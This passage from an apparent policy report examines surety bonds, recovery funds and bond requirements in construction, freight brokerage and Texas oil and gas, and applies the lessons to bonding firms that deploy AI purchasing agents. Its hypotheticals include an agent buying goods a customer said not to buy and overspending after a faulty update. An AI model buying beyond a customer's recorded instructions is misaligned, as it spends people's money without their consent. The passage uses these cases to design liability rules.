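The figure of ten comes from a 2017 study by the Canadian research company CANCEA, which the Surety Association of Canada commissioned, as Ontario Construction News reported. CANCEA's *Surety Bonding in Canada* (2025), for the same client, repeats the figure. The figure describes how often construction firms become insolvent, not how often projects fail. Since sureties turn away firms in poor financial health, bonded firms would go bankrupt less often even if bonds had no effect on anyone's behavior. EY concedes that its analysis does not account for the kinds of private projects that get bonds.

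One result from EY's survey of developers does fit the theory. Nearly five times as many respondents thought that builders in financial trouble put bonded jobs first as thought they put unbonded jobs first. A builder who could lose their house if the bonded job fails would put that job first. Some of the bond's benefit may then come at the expense of the builder's unbonded customers, who have to wait.

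### Builders who could not get a bond

Screening also keeps out some good firms. In GAO's survey, 21 percent of the small builders that obtained a bond between 1990 and 1993 were also refused one in that period. The smallest firms paid an average premium of 3.47 percent on the first $100,000 of a contract, while larger ones paid 1.60 percent.

Minority-owned firms had more trouble getting bonds than other firms. Sureties asked 36.8 percent of them for collateral, compared with 24.7 percent of other firms, and 43.8 percent had lost a chance to bid because the bond took too long, compared with 17.8 percent. Minority-owned firms also tended to be smaller and had about six years less experience, but GAO did not try to measure how much of the gap these differences explained. Sureties' own records may not be enough to answer this question either, because none of the 85 sureties that answered a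 survey for the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Final Report on the Analysis of the Practices of Corporate Sureties* (2013) tracked how many certified minority-owned firms they had accepted or rejected.

Stronger evidence comes from the same 2010 threshold change. Mendoza Lopez (2024), in *Barriers to Entry For Women-and Minority-Owned Businesses in Government Contracting*, found that women- and minority-owned firms took part in more of the contracts that no longer required a bond, and that the effect was larger for small firms. This does not show that these were the firms that ran late, because weaker firms and good firms that the bond requirement had kept out could both have entered.

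In *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026), Mendoza Lopez proposes keeping bonds for large projects but reconsidering them for small ones. Contracting officers already have to check that a builder is responsible, and leaving part of that check to sureties makes it unclear who is accountable for a bad choice. This objection is weaker for AI agents because no official currently checks most deployers.

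Firms have particular difficulty getting bonded when a surety cannot easily seize their assets. *The Impact of Surety Bonding on American Indian and Tribally Owned Contractors* lists trust land and tribal immunity from lawsuits among the barriers to bonding, and estimates that contractors based on reservations get a disproportionately small share of federal construction work. A startup whose only assets are its code and a few months of cash might have similar trouble.

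Bonds can also help newcomers. The Congressional Research Service (2015) describes the view that bonds encourage project owners to hire small firms without much of a track record, because the surety guarantees the work. To make bonds easier to get, the federal Small Business Administration covers part of a surety's losses on small builders. About a tenth of the firms in GAO's survey had used some kind of government help. A state could offer the same coverage to keep small deployers in the market, but it would then pay for some of their failures.

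### A bond for a purchasing agent

Suppose a two-person company runs an agent that buys supplies for restaurants, sometimes with the customer's money and sometimes on the company's own credit, and a state requires the company to post a $300,000 bond. The bond's terms might read as follows.

1. The deployer guarantees that its agent will buy only what the customer's recorded instructions allow, as to item, quantity, seller and total price. It also guarantees to pay for everything the agent orders on the deployer's credit.
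2. A customer may claim any money the agent spent outside those instructions. A seller may claim the price of goods it delivered and the deployer did not pay for. The state's attorney general may file a single claim for many customers.
3. A mismatch between the recorded instructions and the seller's order proves a breach, whether or not the deployer was careless. If the deployer cannot produce the instructions within 14 days, the surety accepts the customer's account unless other records contradict it.
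4. The surety decides each claim within 30 days. If valid claims might exceed $300,000, it waits 90 days and divides the money in proportion.
5. Claims stay open for one year after the customer learns of the purchase, but no longer than two years after the purchase itself.
6. The deployer must tell the surety before it changes the agent's model or raises its spending limits. If it fails to do so, the surety must still pay claimants.
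7. The surety may cancel on 60 days' notice to the state and to every customer. It still answers for earlier purchases, and the agent must stop buying on the day the bond ends unless a new one is in place.
8. The deployer and both founders promise to repay the surety.

The duty is narrow so that a claims handler can check it. In the earlier shirt example, the records of the shopper's instruction not to buy and the retailer's valid order together prove a breach under these terms, and nobody has to explain why the agent placed the order. An agent that follows its instructions but chooses bad olive oil has not breached the bond, even if the customer had something better in mind. If the bond covered poor judgment, the surety and the customer would end up arguing over the quality of every purchase.

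Changes matter more under this bond than under a builder's, because a deployer needs only an afternoon to replace the model that the surety assessed. A builder's surety has to agree to changes in the contract. Requiring consent for every software update would be slow, so this bond requires only notice, and a surety that dislikes the new model can raise the premium at renewal or cancel. If the deployer fails to give notice, the surety still has to pay customers, who should not lose their cover for the deployer's failure, and then seek the money from the founders.

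Letting the attorney general claim on behalf of a group helps people recover losses too small to pursue alone, such as the $31.43 that Fowler's eggs cost, but it does not make the bond any larger. If a faulty update makes the agent overspend by $450 for each of 2,000 customers, they lose $900,000 in total and the bond pays $300,000, or $150 each.

The bond also does not protect strangers. If the agent overloads a supplier's website with orders and other shoppers cannot use it, those shoppers have no claim on the bond, because the deployer promised them nothing under it. The bond could include a duty not to disrupt other people's systems, but it is hard to list in advance every way an agent might injure someone. Liability insurance suits such harm better because its payouts are based on the damages the law awards.

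A surety asked to write this bond today would have few past claims to judge an agent's testing by, so it would probably start with the founders' credit and savings, which it already knows how to judge. That would give the founders a reason to be careful, but two founders with a good agent and no savings might not get the bond.

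## What small license bonds have done in contracting and other trades

California has required contractors to carry a small, cheap license bond for more than half a century. A state that wanted to bond deployers of AI agents might start with something similar, because few firms would have trouble getting it. Washington State and the federal freight trade have tried other bonds.

### Why California's bond stayed small

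The bond began at $1,000 in 1964. CSLB, the state's licensing board, lists the increases up to 2016 and converts each amount into 2020 dollars.

| In force from | Amount of the bond | Value in 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $1,000 | $8,384 |
| 1972 | $2,500 | $15,545 |
| 1980 | $5,000 | $15,772 |
| 1994 | $7,500 | $13,154 |
| 2004 | $10,000 | $13,760 |
| 2007 | $12,500 | $15,670 |
| 2016 | $15,000 | $16,244 |

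After 1972, these increases did little more than make up for inflation. The bond rose again in 2023, to $25,000. CSLB searched the legislative history and found no formula behind the earlier amounts. But a 2001 CSLB study reported that each time the bond went up, people had described the new figure as "the highest amount surety companies can afford to pay" without driving new contractors out of business. The study suggested setting the bond as high as possible without requiring sureties to underwrite it fully. CSLB used the same reasoning in 2020 to arrive at $25,000.

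The amount therefore depends on what sureties will sell without much checking and hardly at all on how much damage a contractor can do. The board did this because it feared that full underwriting would push beginners and people with poor credit out of the trade or into unlicensed work. But a bond that sureties issue without checks cannot keep weak builders out, and keeping them out seems to be how bonds improved federal construction.

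The last bond increase before the study replaced an even weaker safeguard. Until 2016, contractors also had to show $2,500 in working capital, an amount unchanged since 1979. The board said it could not really verify the figure, and legislators dropped the requirement and added $2,500 to the bond instead.

One company offered new contractors the $15,000 bond for $140 in the first year, with no credit check. Contractors could also avoid sureties by giving the state a cashier's check for the full amount, but only 28 applicants had done so by the fall of 2020. Perhaps very few applicants had trouble getting a bond, or perhaps those who did also lacked the $15,000.

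Under an earlier form of deposit, contractors could put $15,000 in a bank and file a certificate with the board. The board had no power to stop them from withdrawing the money, and some customers who made claims found that it was gone. The legislature abolished the option in 2018.

### What the California bond paid

Sureties reported an average of 1,315 payments a year between September 2017 and September 2020. The payments averaged $7,737 each, or about $10.2 million a year in total. In 2002, a monitor appointed to review the board's enforcement cited estimates that California consumers were losing between $60 million and $100 million a year to contractors. The annual bond payments were about a sixth of the lowest estimate, although the two figures are more than fifteen years apart and some of the payments went to workers and suppliers rather than consumers.

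Nearly a fifth of the payments reached the bond's $15,000 limit. Another 22 percent were for exactly $7,500, the most that claimants other than homeowners can collect from one bond. CSLB could not tell how many of these losses were actually $7,500, but it reasonably assumed that most were larger. If so, a legal limit, rather than the size of the loss, determined about two in five payments. People with much larger losses may not have claimed at all. In the first half of 2020, CSLB ordered contractors to pay an average of $36,318 in compensation in cases where it sought to suspend or revoke their licenses.

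CSLB also found that about 49 percent of residential customers' complaints between 2015 and 2020 concerned contracts worth more than $15,000. It concluded that the $15,000 bond covered slightly more than half of the contracts customers complained about. By the same measure, a $25,000 bond would have covered about 64 percent.

The price of a job is a poor guide to the customer's loss, though. A homeowner who pays a $5,000 deposit on a $40,000 kitchen loses only $5,000 if the builder disappears. A $10,000 roof that leaks can ruin furniture and ceilings worth far more than the roof. All of a contractor's customers also share one bond, so a bond that matches the price of one job may not cover two failures. The study's average of about $60,000 for a remodeling project is an even poorer guide, because it gives equal weight to a garage door and a $325,000 luxury bedroom suite.

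When customers must share one bond, it is less of a problem with contractors than it would be with deployers of AI agents. Most contractors fail on one job at a time, and only about a tenth of those with a paid claim had more than one in the same year. An AI agent can fail every customer on the same day. In the earlier example of a purchasing agent, a faulty update cost 2,000 customers $450 each, and a $25,000 bond would pay each of them only $12.50.

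It is harder to say whether the bond makes contractors more careful, because every licensed contractor must have one and there is no similar group without bonds to compare them with. Contractors do seem to dislike claims, since between January and September 2020 they protested 243 of the 782 payments that sureties reported, or 31 percent. The threat of suspension for not repaying the surety may matter more than the bond itself to a contractor who wants to stay in business, but it would matter little to one who was about to leave.

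### Two mistakes in the California study

CSLB reported that license bonds had a loss ratio of about 20 percent, and wrongly inferred that up to 80 percent of contractors met their obligations. A loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums collected, so it does not measure how many contractors met theirs.

The study's own example shows how large the error is. Suppose a surety has 200 bonds of $15,000 each, and 40 of them pay out in full, for a total loss of $600,000. If each contractor paid a $200 premium, the surety would have collected only $40,000. Its loss ratio would be 1,500 percent, and it would soon go bankrupt. A true loss ratio of 20 percent would mean $8,000 in total claims, or roughly one average payment across all 200 bonds.

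Payment records also point to a much lower rate of claims. Sureties made 1,315 payments a year, or about one for every hundred of the roughly 124,000 licensed contractors' e-mail addresses to which the board sent a survey. This does not prove that the other contractors obeyed the law, because customers may not know about the bond or may fail to prove their case. The board opens about 20,000 complaints a year.

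If the 20 percent figure is right, contractors paid about $51 million a year in premiums and claimants received $10.2 million. The figure is uncertain, since it came from a conversation with people in the trade, and the board could not trace the source of an older figure of 27 percent. A low loss ratio is normal for a surety, which expects the bonded party to repay it for claims, and some of the premium on a construction bond pays for investigating the builder. But sureties barely investigate applicants for California's license bond, so contractors and their customers seem to get little for the premiums that don't go to claims. One contractors' association made much the same complaint in 1993, when it said that raising the bond by $2,500 would bring sureties another $6.5 million of "pure profit".

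The second mistake concerns the board's survey, in which 86 percent of respondents said that the cost of the bond did not keep people out of construction. All of them already had licenses, and the mailing list did not include anyone the bond had kept out. License holders also had an interest in having fewer competitors. Only about 4 percent of recipients replied. CSLB acknowledged that the effect on people without a license mattered, but the survey could not measure it.

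In the same survey, CSLB asked contractors what they paid for the bond each month, although sureties normally bill once a year. CSLB said in a note that it could not be sure how people had understood the question and that it had left the answers out, but the main text cites them. Sureties' quoted premiums are better evidence that the bond excludes few people, since a few hundred dollars a year is a minor cost of going into business for most applicants.

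### Who collects in Washington State

Contractors in Washington must register with the state to work legally, so registration there resembles a license. For more than two decades, until 2024, general contractors needed a $12,000 bond and specialists such as painters needed a $6,000 one. They also needed liability insurance of at least $50,000 for property damage and $100,000 for an injury to one person, but they did not have to pass a skills test or a financial check.

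The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Sunrise Review of Residential Contractors* (2008) breaks down the claims that people filed on these bonds in 2007.

| Claimants | Claims filed | Amount sought | Amount paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 631 | $6.9 million | $1.7 million | 24% |
| Suppliers, probably including subcontractors | 1,186 | $14.4 million | $2.8 million | 19% |
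| Government | 878 | $4.8 million | $1.3 million | 27% |
| Workers | 219 | $4.5 million | $0.3 million | 6% |
| Others | 373 | $2.3 million | $0.5 million | 23% |
| Total | 3,287 | $32.9 million | $6.6 million | 20% |

Claimants often ask for more than they are owed, and some settled with the contractor directly, so not all of the unpaid 80 percent was real loss. The state had justified the requirement as protection against unreliable and incompetent contractors, but consumers received only a quarter of the payments. Most of the rest went to suppliers with unpaid bills and to the government, mainly for unpaid workers' compensation premiums. Customers could also receive only a small share of the payments from a bond for deployers of AI agents if cloud providers and software vendors could claim on it too.

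Consumers also had to sue to collect. In a sample of 359 lawsuits against contractors' bonds between 2005 and 2007, the average claim was $29,473, far more than any of the bonds could pay. Some disputes were too large for small claims court but too small to interest a lawyer, and the legal fees could exceed what the consumer was likely to recover. Contractors discouraged suits by threatening to go bankrupt.

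Some contractors closed their companies and opened new ones under different names. In California, a contractor's license requires a qualified individual to supervise the work, but some businesses pay that person only for the use of their name. The Contractors State License Board (CSLB) took 317 legal actions over failures of supervision between January 2018 and late 2020. Both kinds of evasion would be easier for a company that deploys AI agents, because it has no building sites to visit and can quickly move its software to a new company.

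Registration may have made customers less careful. Many took it as proof of competence, and the Washington State Department of Licensing concluded that the system gave them "a false sense of security". The department cites a 2003 survey of 51 homeowners who had paid their contractor in full but still faced claims on their homes from suppliers the contractor had not paid. About 30 percent knew that a registration program existed, and only 6 percent had looked up their contractor. The sample is small, but it suggests that a public register does little if people have to remember to consult it.

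The department recommended asking applicants about their former businesses, requiring two years of experience, and considering larger bonds. The legislature acted on some of these recommendations in 2023. Bonds rose to $30,000 for general contractors and $15,000 for specialists in July 2024, and the state now reserves half of each bond for consumers, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Higher contractor bonds will help consumers stuck with shoddy construction* (2024). The state also refuses to register the successor to a company with an unpaid court judgment for contracting work. But consumers must still sue and win before they can collect.

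### Recovery funds

Some states also run a recovery fund, which pays customers who cannot collect money a contractor owes them. The department's review counts 11 such states in one place and 13 in another. The money usually comes from a small part of contractors' license fees.

Minnesota created its fund in 1994, and by 2008 it was paying out more than $1 million a year. A customer first had to win a final judgment and make every effort to collect from the contractor. The fund then paid the customer's direct losses up to $75,000, with a limit of $150,000 for all claims against one contractor. If the claims exceeded that limit, the customers shared the money in proportion to their claims. The state took over the customer's right to the debt and pursued the contractor for it.

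A fund like this can pay much larger claims than a small bond. It also excludes nobody, because contractors don't need a surety's approval to join. But careful contractors pay the same fee as careless ones, as with the flat insurance premium in the earlier model, so any deterrent has to come from the state's efforts to recover the money from the contractor and its power to revoke the license. By the time Minnesota's fund paid a claim, the contractor had usually already lost the license.

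Washington finances its new fund differently, with the fines contractors pay for breaking the registration law. Only violators pay, but the fund's income depends on how actively the state enforces the law. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Homeowner Recovery Program Report* (2025) puts total deposits at $748,300 by December 2025, nearly a year and a half after the fund opened. Since July 2026, homeowners with a court judgment have been able to apply for up to $25,000 each, after collecting what they can from the contractor's bond.

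The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 18.27.410* limits the fund's spending each year to 80 percent of its balance at the end of the previous year. With $748,300 in the account, the limit would be about $599,000, or about 24 payments of the maximum amount. The state has more than 66,000 registered contractors. When the money runs out, applicants go on a waiting list, according to the department's *Homeowner Recovery Fund*.

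Such limits keep a fund solvent, but they would be a serious drawback if one AI agent harmed many people. Under Minnesota's limit of $150,000 per contractor, the 2,000 customers of the faulty purchasing agent would receive $75 each. A fund without the limit could pay them in full, but that one failure would use up most of what Minnesota's fund spends in a year.

### The freight-broker bond

A freight broker finds truckers to carry other companies' goods. Federal law requires the broker to have a bond or trust fund, and a trucker can claim on it if the broker takes the shipper's money and does not pay the trucker. It is easy to check whether the broker has paid for a delivery, as it is with the promise in the earlier example to pay for everything an agent orders.

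In October 2013 the bond required of freight brokers rose from $10,000 to $75,000. In Miller's *Broker Bond Clash Continues After Law Sets Higher Minimum*, the head of the main brokers' association said supporters wanted to stop "fly-by-night operators". The two largest groups representing truckers also backed the increase. Many small brokers opposed it, and some accused its supporters of trying to get rid of small competitors.

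Thousands of brokers soon lost their permission to operate. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates the trade, reported that an association of small brokers counted 21,565 brokers on October 1, 2013, and 8,218 revocations (38 percent of all brokers) between December 1 and late January (FMCSA, 2015). Among freight forwarders, a related business with the same new requirement, 72 percent lost their registration.

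These numbers probably overstate the loss to the industry. In CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase*, a representative of the main brokers' association says that many of the firms had been inactive for some time and that the government's list was out of date. The association had supported the increase, so it had reason to play down the damage. But DAT, which runs a network that connects brokers and truckers, also reported that only a few of the brokers on it had lost their authority, although most of them were small. Heavy Duty Trucking said that brokerage had never been a major source of income for many of the departing firms, and it counted about 2,000 new brokers in 2013 before the year ended.

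Premiums for the brokers who stayed varied widely. One small broker told FMCSA that her annual premium had gone from $900 to $3,500 and that she could barely stay in business at the old price. Another was quoted $3,500, shopped around, and then got an offer of $1,300 from the same company. DAT gave a typical range of $4,000 to $5,500. The first broker's premium roughly quadrupled while her bond became seven and a half times larger. A bigger bond need not cost proportionally more, but even $3,500 is a heavy expense for a business that earns little.

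FMCSA's *Amendments to Implement Certain Provisions of the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2013) estimated a smaller burden of $15.9 million a year, or about $670 for each broker and forwarder then registered. The small brokers' association predicted that less competition would raise prices for shippers, and believed that truckers were being paid less. Both could happen if the surviving brokers kept a larger share of what shippers paid. The association offered no measurements of freight rates to support these claims.

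The higher bond did not keep newcomers out for long. FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* (2023) estimates that 1.3 percent of brokers, or about 429, had their bond or trust fund drawn on in 2022. This implies there were about 33,000 brokers, about 50 percent more than before the increase. There might have been even more without the increase, but many small firms could clearly get a $75,000 bond.

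The 2013 increase in the bond to $75,000 did not end the failure to pay truckers. The average claim is about $1,900, so about 40 unpaid claims are enough to exhaust the bond. FMCSA, which cautions that it had limited data, estimates that 18 percent of the brokers with claims in a year, or about 77 firms, may owe more than $75,000. When that happens, the surety often hands the money to a court, and after a slow and costly procedure the truckers usually receive only a share of what they are owed. The independent truckers' association, which had supported the increase, told the agency that the higher bond had not solved the problem of dishonest brokers who steal transportation services worth more than the bond.

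A bond deters a broker who expects to be around to repay the surety, but it has much less effect on one who plans to book as many loads as possible and disappear. That broker pays only one year's premium, and the bond may even help the fraud by persuading truckers to trust a stranger. Sureties told FMCSA that they often see a rush of claims against a broker who no longer answers. Some truckers asked for a bond of $100,000 or $250,000, or one that rises with the broker's revenue, but the agency had no power to change an amount that Congress had set.

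FMCSA tightened the surrounding rules instead, and brokers have had to comply since January 16, 2026. According to FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility Rule Overview and Compliance Requirements*, a trust fund may now hold only cash, letters of credit from federally insured institutions, or US Treasury bonds. This should prevent the problem California had with missing deposits. Loan and finance companies can no longer manage the trust funds, and a surety that breaks the rules is barred from the business for three years.

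The most important change is that FMCSA can now suspend a broker quickly. A surety must tell the agency within two business days if a payment has reduced a broker's bond below $75,000, or if it has received valid claims that will do so. The broker then has seven days to restore the full amount or lose its permission to operate. Sureties had complained that a failing broker could keep taking loads while claims piled up, leaving less of the bond for each trucker. Seven days may be quick enough for a broker who books loads by phone, but an AI purchasing agent could place thousands of orders in that time, so a similar rule for deployers would have to stop the agent within hours.

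## What larger bonds did to oil and gas producers

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that it cannot leak methane or pollute groundwater. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue, so a producer with few assets may abandon the well instead. A well with no solvent owner is called an orphan, and taxpayers either pay to plug it or live with any leaks. States require bonds to prevent this. Texas extended its requirement to all producers in 2002, and its records on thousands of them show which firms left and what happened to their wells.

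### The Texas rule

The Texas legislature passed the law in June 2001. The Railroad Commission, which despite its name regulates oil and gas, began enforcing it in March 2002. Before that, Texas had only a partial requirement, dating from 1991. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licenses, so the rule took twelve months to cover them all.

This rule is more accurately described as a "universal bond requirement", the term used in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, although summaries often call it an insurance rule. The abstract of the main study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), refers to "an insurance requirement", and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) says that firms had to buy private insurance. Under the current *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104*, producers can provide a bond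 for individual wells, a blanket bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit. They can also use an insurance policy that pays for plugging a particular well, but that is much narrower than liability insurance. The security is meant to pay for plugging wells, closing waste pits and cleaning up sites, according to *Texas* (2019), a summary of the state's rules.

The Texas results are therefore mainly evidence about bonds, which a producer has to repay, rather than insurance. The price of a Texas bond depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association, whereas sureties sell California's license bond without much checking.

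Boomhower sorted producers into five equal groups by size. A fifth of them took in less than about $26,600 a year (in 2010 dollars), and four-fifths took in less than about $1.05 million. The largest took in nearly $2.3 billion. Two sources put the state's average cost of plugging a well at $5,600 and $23,000, with the higher figure including site cleanup, so plugging one or two wells could use up a very small producer's revenue for the year. If the model of the judgment-proof firm is right, a bond should change what small producers do and have little effect on large ones, which would have had to pay anyway.

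The renewal dates allowed a second comparison. The commission assigned each producer's renewal month, so producers could not choose when the rule would first apply to them. In September 2002, a firm that had renewed in August already had a bond, while a similar firm due to renew in November did not, and both faced the same oil price. Boomhower also checked the main results against Louisiana, which had a similar industry and no such rule change.

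### Who left and what happened to their wells

Many small producers gave up their licenses when the bond came due. The table shows the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each twelve-month period from March to February.

| Producers by size | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
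| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower's main estimates of the effect are 5 to 7 percentage points across all producers. The comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5 points, again with no increase among the largest firms. Some of the small producers would probably have closed within a few years anyway, which may be one reason so few left the year after.

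Production fell much less than the number of firms did. Among the smallest 80 percent of producers, becoming bonded reduced production by about 5 percent. Renewing a license in the years before and after had no measurable effect on production.

Producers in the three smallest groups transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to other operators during the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0 percent in the surrounding years. (A lease is the right to produce from a piece of land and can include several wells.) The rate for their best leases rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Most of the extra transfers happened in the month when a producer had to post its bond or in the two months before. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

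Violations of the state's rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells fell by about a third per lease among the smallest 80 percent of producers. Large producers showed no meaningful change. Boomhower measures the change from June 2001, when the law passed, because producers could start preparing for it then. When he allows for a trend over time, the estimated fall for the average firm is 22 to 24 percent, but this result is less certain because the margin of error reaches almost to zero.

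Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent in the comparison with Louisiana. About half of the blowout records lacked a drilling-permit number, so Boomhower could not reliably match every blowout to a small or large firm and used statewide totals instead.

The number of orphan wells also fell sharply. Before March 2003, departing producers left about 8 orphan wells for every 100 leases they had operated. Afterward they left about 2.5, and the total fell from around 16 wells a month to 3. The state's list omits orphan wells it has since plugged. Boomhower sees no reason to think the state favored wells from either period in choosing which to plug, although bond money could have helped it plug the later ones.

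The "before" figures include producers that quit during the first year rather than post a bond. If they abandoned their wells, the state had no new bond money to draw on. Any new bond requirement has this weakness, because it doesn't cover the firms it drives out at the start.

Other explanations for the improvement seem unlikely. Boomhower lists every oil and gas rule that Texas introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002, and the rest were mainly procedural, such as allowing electronic filing of drilling permits or extending tax credits.

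### Why some of the exit was a benefit

Boomhower estimates that the rule drove out about a tenth of the smallest firms in one year. Some judgment-proof firms stay in business only because other people pay part of their costs, and one of the rule's aims is to make such firms leave if they can't stay in business once a bond makes them pay.

The Texas evidence fits this explanation fairly well. The producers with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and other producers took over their better wells. The oil and gas that nobody went on producing was expensive to extract, and Boomhower concludes that the social cost of producing it may have exceeded the benefit. He values the harm from an average orphan well at about $120,000, far more than the cost of plugging it. About $109,000 of that is for the risk of polluted groundwater. This figure is very rough because he derives it partly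 from a survey of what Texans would pay to avoid that risk.

Some careful producers may have left because they had too little savings to get a bond, and the exit rates don't distinguish them from careless ones. The case for the rule is that the industry kept most of its output while its environmental record improved. The freight-broker bond had no comparable evidence in its favor. The regulator could count the brokers who left, but nobody had measured whether they were the ones who cheated truckers.

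### Selling a well to avoid its cleanup

A producer that can afford to plug a well may still avoid paying by selling it to one that cannot. Suppose a well will earn $5,000 a year for four more years and then cost $71,000 to plug. A large company that expects to pay for the plugging would lose $51,000 by keeping it. A company with no other assets could deposit $4,000 as a bond, collect the $20,000 in earnings, abandon the well unplugged and forfeit the deposit. It would gain $16,000, so both companies benefit from a sale even if the buyer runs the well no better than the seller.

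If the buyer had to deposit the full $71,000, it would lose the same $51,000 as the seller, so the two would gain nothing from the sale. But a buyer that could run the well for $3,000 a year less would lose only $39,000. If the seller paid it $45,000 to take the well, both would be better off, and the deposit would cover the plugging. A large enough bond would therefore stop sales meant to escape the cleanup but still allow sales to buyers who are better at running old wells.

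Real sales can have either motive. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. Excluding large mergers and transfers within the same company, about 8 percent of wells changed operators in a typical year, or one sale every 13 years for the average well.

Wells with low expected revenue changed hands more often. Armitage explains in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that the most valuable quarter of wells tended to go to buyers larger than the seller, while the rest tended to go to smaller ones. People in the industry call selling to smaller buyers selling "down the food chain".

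Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap was wider when the buyer was small. Compared with wells that large firms had kept, wells that small firms had kept were only about 4 points less likely to have been plugged, while wells sold by large firms to small ones were about 9 points less likely and wells sold by one small firm to another about 13 points less likely.

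Sellers choose which wells to sell, and they might choose those that are hardest to plug. Armitage and colleagues compared wells of similar age, depth, location and production, and looked separately at wells sold just after large mergers. The gap remained, but Armitage says the analysis does not perfectly isolate the effect of a sale. Total production was about the same whether or not a well was sold, but sold wells were more likely to be producing at all, which suggests that some buyers could run them more cheaply.

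The Colorado Sun describes a pattern of large operators in Colorado passing spent wells to smaller companies, often shell companies. One small operator, KT Resources, had $317,000 in bonds for 107 wells, or just under $3,000 per well. The state's list of orphan wells grew from 215 in 2020 to about 960 in 2024.

Several states are considering whether to require a larger bond when a well is sold. Small buyers would pay more for the bond than large ones, and Armitage thinks the merits of the requirement depend on why. If a surety charges a small firm more because the firm is likely to walk away, the high price usefully discourages a risky sale. If the surety cannot tell a reliable small firm from an unreliable one, the requirement will also stop some useful sales. Nobody has measured how much each reason matters.

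### The shortfall on federal land

Bonds on federal land have covered only a small part of cleanup costs. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the average bond was $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008, and that 84 percent of the bonds linked to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. In 2023, the Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, reported about $425 million in bonds for 110,000 wells. That is roughly $3,900 per well, about a twentieth of the bureau's average cleanup cost of $71,000.

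Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) estimates that bonds at this level would leave taxpayers with $6.2 billion in costs if every producer on federal land abandoned all its wells. The actual cost would be much smaller because many producers are solvent and will clean up their own wells, although sales of wells to financially weaker firms increase it.

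The shortfall arose because the minimum bonds, set in 1951 and 1960, took no account of inflation or the number of wells. The bureau raised them in 2024, but in June 2026 it proposed returning to the old amounts. Taxpayers for Common Sense compares both sets of minimums with cleanup costs of $71,000 per well.

| | Bond for one lease | Bond for all of a producer's leases in a state |
|---|---|---|
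| Minimum under the 2024 rule | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Minimum proposed in 2026 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Median cleanup cost | $71,000 | $497,000 |
| Average cleanup cost | $994,000 | $4,686,000 |

The averages are far higher than the medians because a few bonds cover very many wells. The 2024 minimums are enough to cover cleanup under the typical bond but far too small for the largest ones. A producer with a single well on one lease, meanwhile, must guarantee twice its likely cleanup cost. Setting the amount per well would fit both cases better.

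The Bureau of Land Management argues in *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) that higher minimum bonds tie up capital and that many small producers may be unable to get them without heavy collateral and high premiums. It acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. Instead of high minimums, it plans to rely on reviewing every bond at least once every five years and demanding more from risky producers.

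Past experience gives little reason to trust that approach. The bureau could already demand larger bonds under the old rule, yet 70 percent of statewide bonds were at the minimum, according to figures that the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2026) quotes from the bureau's 2024 rulemaking. The bureau has since made its reviews stricter, which may help. The Western Environmental Law Center's *Comments on Proposed Oil and Gas Leasing Rule* (2026) points out that the proposal neither disputes the $71,000 figure nor offers a new one.

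Comments on the proposal closed on August 24, 2026, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the 2024 minimums still apply to new leases. The bureau has extended the deadline for raising older statewide bonds to June 22, 2027, the same month as the deadline for single-lease bonds, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

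### From wells to AI agents

A company could use the same kind of transfer to avoid paying for its AI agents' failures, and much faster. In an afternoon, it could set up a second company with almost no assets and move the agent, its customer accounts and its instructions there. It could also keep using a copy of the agent. A well stays in place after a sale, so a regulator can find it, and Texas can shut down production from a lease whose operator breaks the rules. But without a register of agents, a regulator might never learn that one had moved.

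It is also harder to decide how large an agent's bond should be. An engineer can estimate what a well will cost to plug before anyone drills it, and the bureau's estimates run from $35,000 to $200,000. Switching off an agent costs almost nothing. The harm comes from what it does while running, and can range from a $31 grocery order to the loss of a client's entire database.

Dana and Wiseman (2015), in *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, distinguish two kinds of risk in gas drilling. It is fairly certain that some operators will abandon their wells, while other damage may appear only years later and be hard to trace. They recommend both bonds and compulsory insurance, but think insurance generally works better, especially for long-term risks. Most harm from AI agents is uncertain in size, like the second kind of risk, but it usually appears much sooner.

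The fall in orphan wells is therefore weak evidence of what a bond would do for AI agents, because every producer knew it would face cleanup costs. The falls in violations and blowouts are better evidence, because these events are uncertain and depend on how carefully a firm works. The bonds were meant to pay for cleanup, so violations and blowouts probably fell mainly because sureties checked producers' records and weak producers left. Sureties could do this because the state had recorded each producer's violations for years, but no state has a similar record for deployers of AI agents.

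## What occupational licensing does to quality, prices and entry

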